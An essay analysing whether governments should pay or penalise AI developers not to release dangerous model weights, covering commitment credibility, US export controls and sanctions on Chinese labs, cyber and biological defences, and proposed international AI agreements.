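The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an enemy who sees the bridge burning knows to expect a fight. Giving up choices can also protect people from threats. Schelling's examples include the secret ballot, which makes voters not worth intimidating because they can't prove how they voted.

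A government that visibly couldn't pay would be a poor target for extortion. The company that would lose $100 million by publishing its closed model would gain nothing by threatening to, and a newcomer would have no reason to spend $300 million on a model it didn't want to release. But a developer that stood to gain $200 million from publishing would publish, and the government would suffer $2 billion of harm that a $200 million payment could have prevented.

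Schelling stressed that the other side has to see the commitment and believe it is hard to escape. In 1991 Italy passed a law freezing the assets of kidnap victims' families to stop them from paying ransoms, so some families hid kidnappings from the police. In 2023 dozens of governments pledged not to pay ransomware gangs from central government funds, but they face no penalty for breaking the pledge. A ban on paying for AI restraint would have similar gaps. The legislature could repeal it, and officials could disguise a payment as a research grant or a large order for the developer's software.

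The temptation to use such gaps grows with the harm a release would do. In the running example, a government that breaks its pledge and pays $200 million saves $1.8 billion. It will keep the pledge only if breaking it would cost more than that, mainly by attracting later demands. Suppose paying would encourage thieves who are bluffing, each with an even chance of collecting $200 million. Each thief would cost the government $100 million on average, so refusing to pay the developer is worthwhile only if it deters more than 18 of them. If the release would do $20 billion of harm, refusing must deter more than 198. Few people could steal a leading model, so nobody would believe that the government was refusing in order to deter thieves.

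A government's pledge never to pay is least believable when the AI model is most dangerous, and an extortionist can work this out. The officials who have to keep the pledge would also face the harm immediately, while most of the benefit would go to their successors. If they gave in, the government would be worse off than if it had promised nothing, because everyone would have seen it break a public commitment. Refusing to ransom a hostage is an easier choice, since it risks one life now to protect perhaps several later, and even there studies disagree about whether refusing deters kidnappers.

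A pledge never to pay thieves would be easier to keep, because paying a thief achieves little. If there is an 80% chance that a copy gets out anyway, a $200 million payment prevents only $400 million of harm on average. Breaking the pledge would save a net $200 million, and deterring three later thieves would outweigh that. A government could therefore credibly refuse to pay thieves while still paying developers.

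### What American law can reach

A penalty can also deter a developer that really wants to publish, if the developer would lose more from the penalty than it would gain by publishing. The US government showed how quickly it can act against a company on its own territory in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two strongest models, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The order took both models offline for 18 days. According to Lawfare, the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model, only to the chips that train them.

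Export law is much weaker against open release. A January 2025 rule restricted exports of model weights but excluded open-weight models, as well as closed models trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the exemption covered any publicly available model that people could pass on without restriction. A developer could apparently escape the controls by publishing its weights. The government began withdrawing the rule in May 2025.

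Congress could instead require developers to get a licence before publishing model weights. A developer would probably challenge such a law on free speech grounds. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but courts have not settled whether it also protects model weights, which are billions of learned numbers that no human wrote or can read.

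Courts could also make developers pay for the damage their models do. Suppose victims have a one-in-four chance of proving that a published model caused their losses. A developer expecting to gain $200 million from publishing would be deterred only if the damages came to more than $800 million. That could deter a large technology company, but a start-up with $50 million can't lose more than that, however large the judgment. An anonymous thief would lose nothing, because victims wouldn't know whom to sue.

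### Threats against Chinese labs

The United States has threatened Chinese AI companies far more often than it has punished them. In 2025 officials considered adding several labs to the Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence before supplying listed companies with controlled American technology. They also considered an official warning against Chinese models, supply-chain rules, and an order making American hosts of those models liable for security breaches. *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials who feared regulation would slow innovation blocked all four plans. By June 2026 a government panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

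In 2026, US officials mostly threatened penalties for copying models. In April the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign companies of exploiting American models, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for companies that stole technology through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Kratsios defended open models the same week, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

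The White House's AI framework relies on companies volunteering their closed models for review, and it explicitly leaves open models alone once they are public. One person familiar with the talks told Axios that China doesn't care about being in Washington's good graces (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

In November officials were discussing whether to make American companies disclose which Chinese models they use, a way to discourage use of the models without banning them (AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026)). Four days after that report, the Commerce Department put a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on the Entity List, though the reason was suspected diversion of chips to China (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026)).

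These penalties could therefore discourage copying, but they give companies no reason to publish less. A Chinese company that trained a dangerous model without copying and on lawfully bought chips could publish it without triggering any of them.

### Why penalties fail abroad

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has been on the Entity List since January 2025. It published GLM-5.2 the day after the order against Anthropic and, according to Lawfare, advertised it as a model that no border could cut off. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China cite this finding in a joint report and add that anyone could strip the Z.ai model's safeguards for a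 few thousand dollars in computing costs.

Z.ai's case doesn't show that penalties can never work on a foreign lab. The United States had listed the company for helping China's military, so keeping its weights private wouldn't have removed it from the list. Iran faced the same problem in 2018, when complying with the nuclear deal didn't spare it from US sanctions.

A government that threatens sanctions also has a credibility problem. Chinese models were the three most used in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, so cutting them off would hurt American businesses. It also wouldn't delete the copies that those businesses and others have already downloaded.

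Controls on chips are more promising because they take effect before a developer has anything to publish. If they doubled a newcomer's cost from $300 million to $600 million, an even chance of a $1.1 billion payment would no longer cover it. In November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on selling AI chips to data centres abroad that serve other companies, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes American labs cutting off access to their models' outputs at the same time. But a shortage of computing power is also one reason Chinese developers publish weights.

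Beijing could stop its labs from publishing weights far more easily than Washington can. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open models. But the draft controls it proposed in October would simplify licensing for open-source exports, which suggests it doesn't yet want to stop them.

### Combining a penalty with a payment

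A government can penalize a developer for publishing and also pay it not to publish. The penalty lowers what the developer gains by publishing, so a smaller payment is enough to compensate it. But if the price is negotiated, the penalty has little effect on it until the penalty passes a threshold.

| Expected penalty for publishing | Developer's gain from publishing | Price at an even split |
|---|---|---|
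| None | $200 million | $1.1 billion |
| $100 million | $100 million | $1.05 billion |
| $190 million | $10 million | $1.005 billion |
| $210 million | $10 million loss | Nothing, if the government knows this |

A penalty for publishing the weights barely lowers the negotiated price if it is even slightly too small to make the developer lose by publishing. Most of the price reflects the government's fear of a release, which the penalty doesn't reduce. Once the penalty is large enough that the developer would lose by publishing, its threat to publish is no longer credible and the government no longer has to pay anything.

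Payments and penalties work together better when the price is published. In the earlier example with four possible gains from publishing the weights, a price of $200 million was enough to dissuade a developer that would gain $100 million or $200 million, and the average cost including harm was $1.1 billion. With a $210 million penalty added, the same price also dissuades a developer that would gain $400 million, and the average cost falls to $650 million. The price is still low enough to keep newcomers away.

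A penalty also changes the baseline in Nozick's test for telling threats from offers. Once the law forbids publishing a dangerous model, demanding money not to publish it is a threat by that test, even if the same demand might have been an offer before.

A foreign state may apply the same test to the payer. A coalition might stop sales of the 10,000 AI chips a country buys each year, then promise to restore them if the country's labs keep their weights private. The country would gain 10,000 chips a year compared with its position during the cutoff, but compared with its position before the cutoff, it would gain nothing and give up the right to publish. Its government would have some reason to compare the coalition to the employer who traps workers on Zimmerman's island. If the coalition promised 20,000 chips instead, only the second 10,000 would clearly be an offer.

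The coalition could reply that it never owed anyone chips, and that nobody has a right to publish a weapon. That reply would be stronger if the coalition accepted the same limits. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes that all models, American ones included, pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before they are sold in the United States. A foreign lab would have less reason to call this rule coercion, though it would influence only labs that want American customers.

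Even if the coalition is in the right, a state that feels bullied can look for another supplier. According to the Atlantic Council, Xi Jinping promised developing countries help with AI and praised open models in July 2026, a day after 29 countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Such alternatives reduce what a coalition can achieve by withholding its own benefits.

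### Making a release less harmful

Defences reduce the payment anyone can demand, because it depends on how much harm a release would do. If the government halves that harm to $1 billion, the even-split price falls from $1.1 billion to $600 million. A newcomer with an even chance of payment then expects $300 million, no more than its model costs to build. If the harm falls to $500 million, the price is $350 million. Below $200 million of harm, no payment would benefit both sides, and the government can let the developer publish.

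Better defences also make a refusal to pay more believable. Suppose that spending $600 million on them reduces the harm from a release from $2 billion to $500 million. The government would then save only $300 million by breaking its pledge and paying, instead of $1.8 billion. Unlike a payment to one developer, defences also reduce the harm whoever publishes the weights. If a release happened, the government would be $900 million better off for having built them, even if the weights came from a lab it didn't know about.

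The main task in defending against hacking is to find and fix software flaws before attackers have models good enough to exploit them. Developers can help by giving defenders early access to a closed model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so they can fix flaws in the months before open models catch up. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for spreading defensive AI tools widely through a mix of open and closed models.

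But many organisations are slow to install fixes. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. If large banks weren't ready, small hospitals and water companies probably aren't either.

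Biological defences take longer to put in place than a software fix, which can reach millions of computers overnight. A vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Some preparation is possible in advance: companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile masks and monitor sewage for new viruses. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* for combining this kind of preparation with technical safeguards and new standards. Until the preparation is in place, a holder who wanted to keep the price of a threat high could base the threat on biology instead of hacking.

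Payments and defences can therefore complement each other. A year of restraint is worth much more to a government that uses it to fix its systems than to one that will be just as vulnerable afterwards.

### How exposed are current proposals?

Several proposals for international AI agreements would reward states for restraint. They mainly address the development of dangerous AI rather than the publication of weights, but a state could still try to raise its reward by making itself look more dangerous.

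In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe sketches a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate AI at home, share its benefits and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. A state with no AI labs could join, so it wouldn't need to threaten anyone to qualify. How much a state could gain from a threat depends on how members divide the benefits. O'Keefe intends the benefits partly to compensate states for the burden of regulation, which is heaviest for those with advanced labs. A government that expected to join might therefore build up a lab first, much as chemical plants raised their output before regulators set their limits. Dividing the benefits by population or need would remove that incentive. Under O'Keefe's plan, members would also stop outsiders from undercutting them, which would make staying out less attractive without raising the reward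 for joining.

The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water supplied by the United States. A coalition that shares chips runs a similar risk if a member later leaves.

Under other benefit-sharing schemes, the United States would tailor its offers, which might include money, monitored access to its best models, military protection or a say in how it develops AI. To persuade a serious rival to stop its own programme, it might have to share real power. These schemes are the most exposed to extortion, since a state gets more if it has a more threatening programme to give up. At least one advocate acknowledges that the offers might lead states to speed up their AI programmes to gain bargaining power, but hopes that careful design can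 prevent this. The new Shanghai organisation gives states an alternative to the American offers, so a state could also get more by letting the United States and China compete for it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race to build superhuman AI, has drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval, and anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a monitored site. States that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those reluctant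 to join might face sanctions. The coalition would suppress any AI development that threatened the halt.

A small state would gain little by threatening this coalition, because starting a dangerous programme would bring sanctions and the loss of its chips rather than a better offer. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every state to join once it understands the danger, and rely on pressure to bring in the rest. This deterrent depends on the coalition controlling the chip supply, and it is much weaker against models that already exist.

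The agreement is more vulnerable to demands from its two leaders, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months if China did not pause too. Each country would therefore need the other to stay in the agreement, and either could demand concessions for staying. The other members would struggle to punish either one.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) would let a member leave an agreement of this kind in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed and would press other states to join, but that members can't shut down one another's data centres, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. A right to withdraw gives a member something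 to bargain with, as North Korea found in 1993 when it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Four months might be long enough to respond to a new data centre, but on the first day a departing member could publish any weights it already had.
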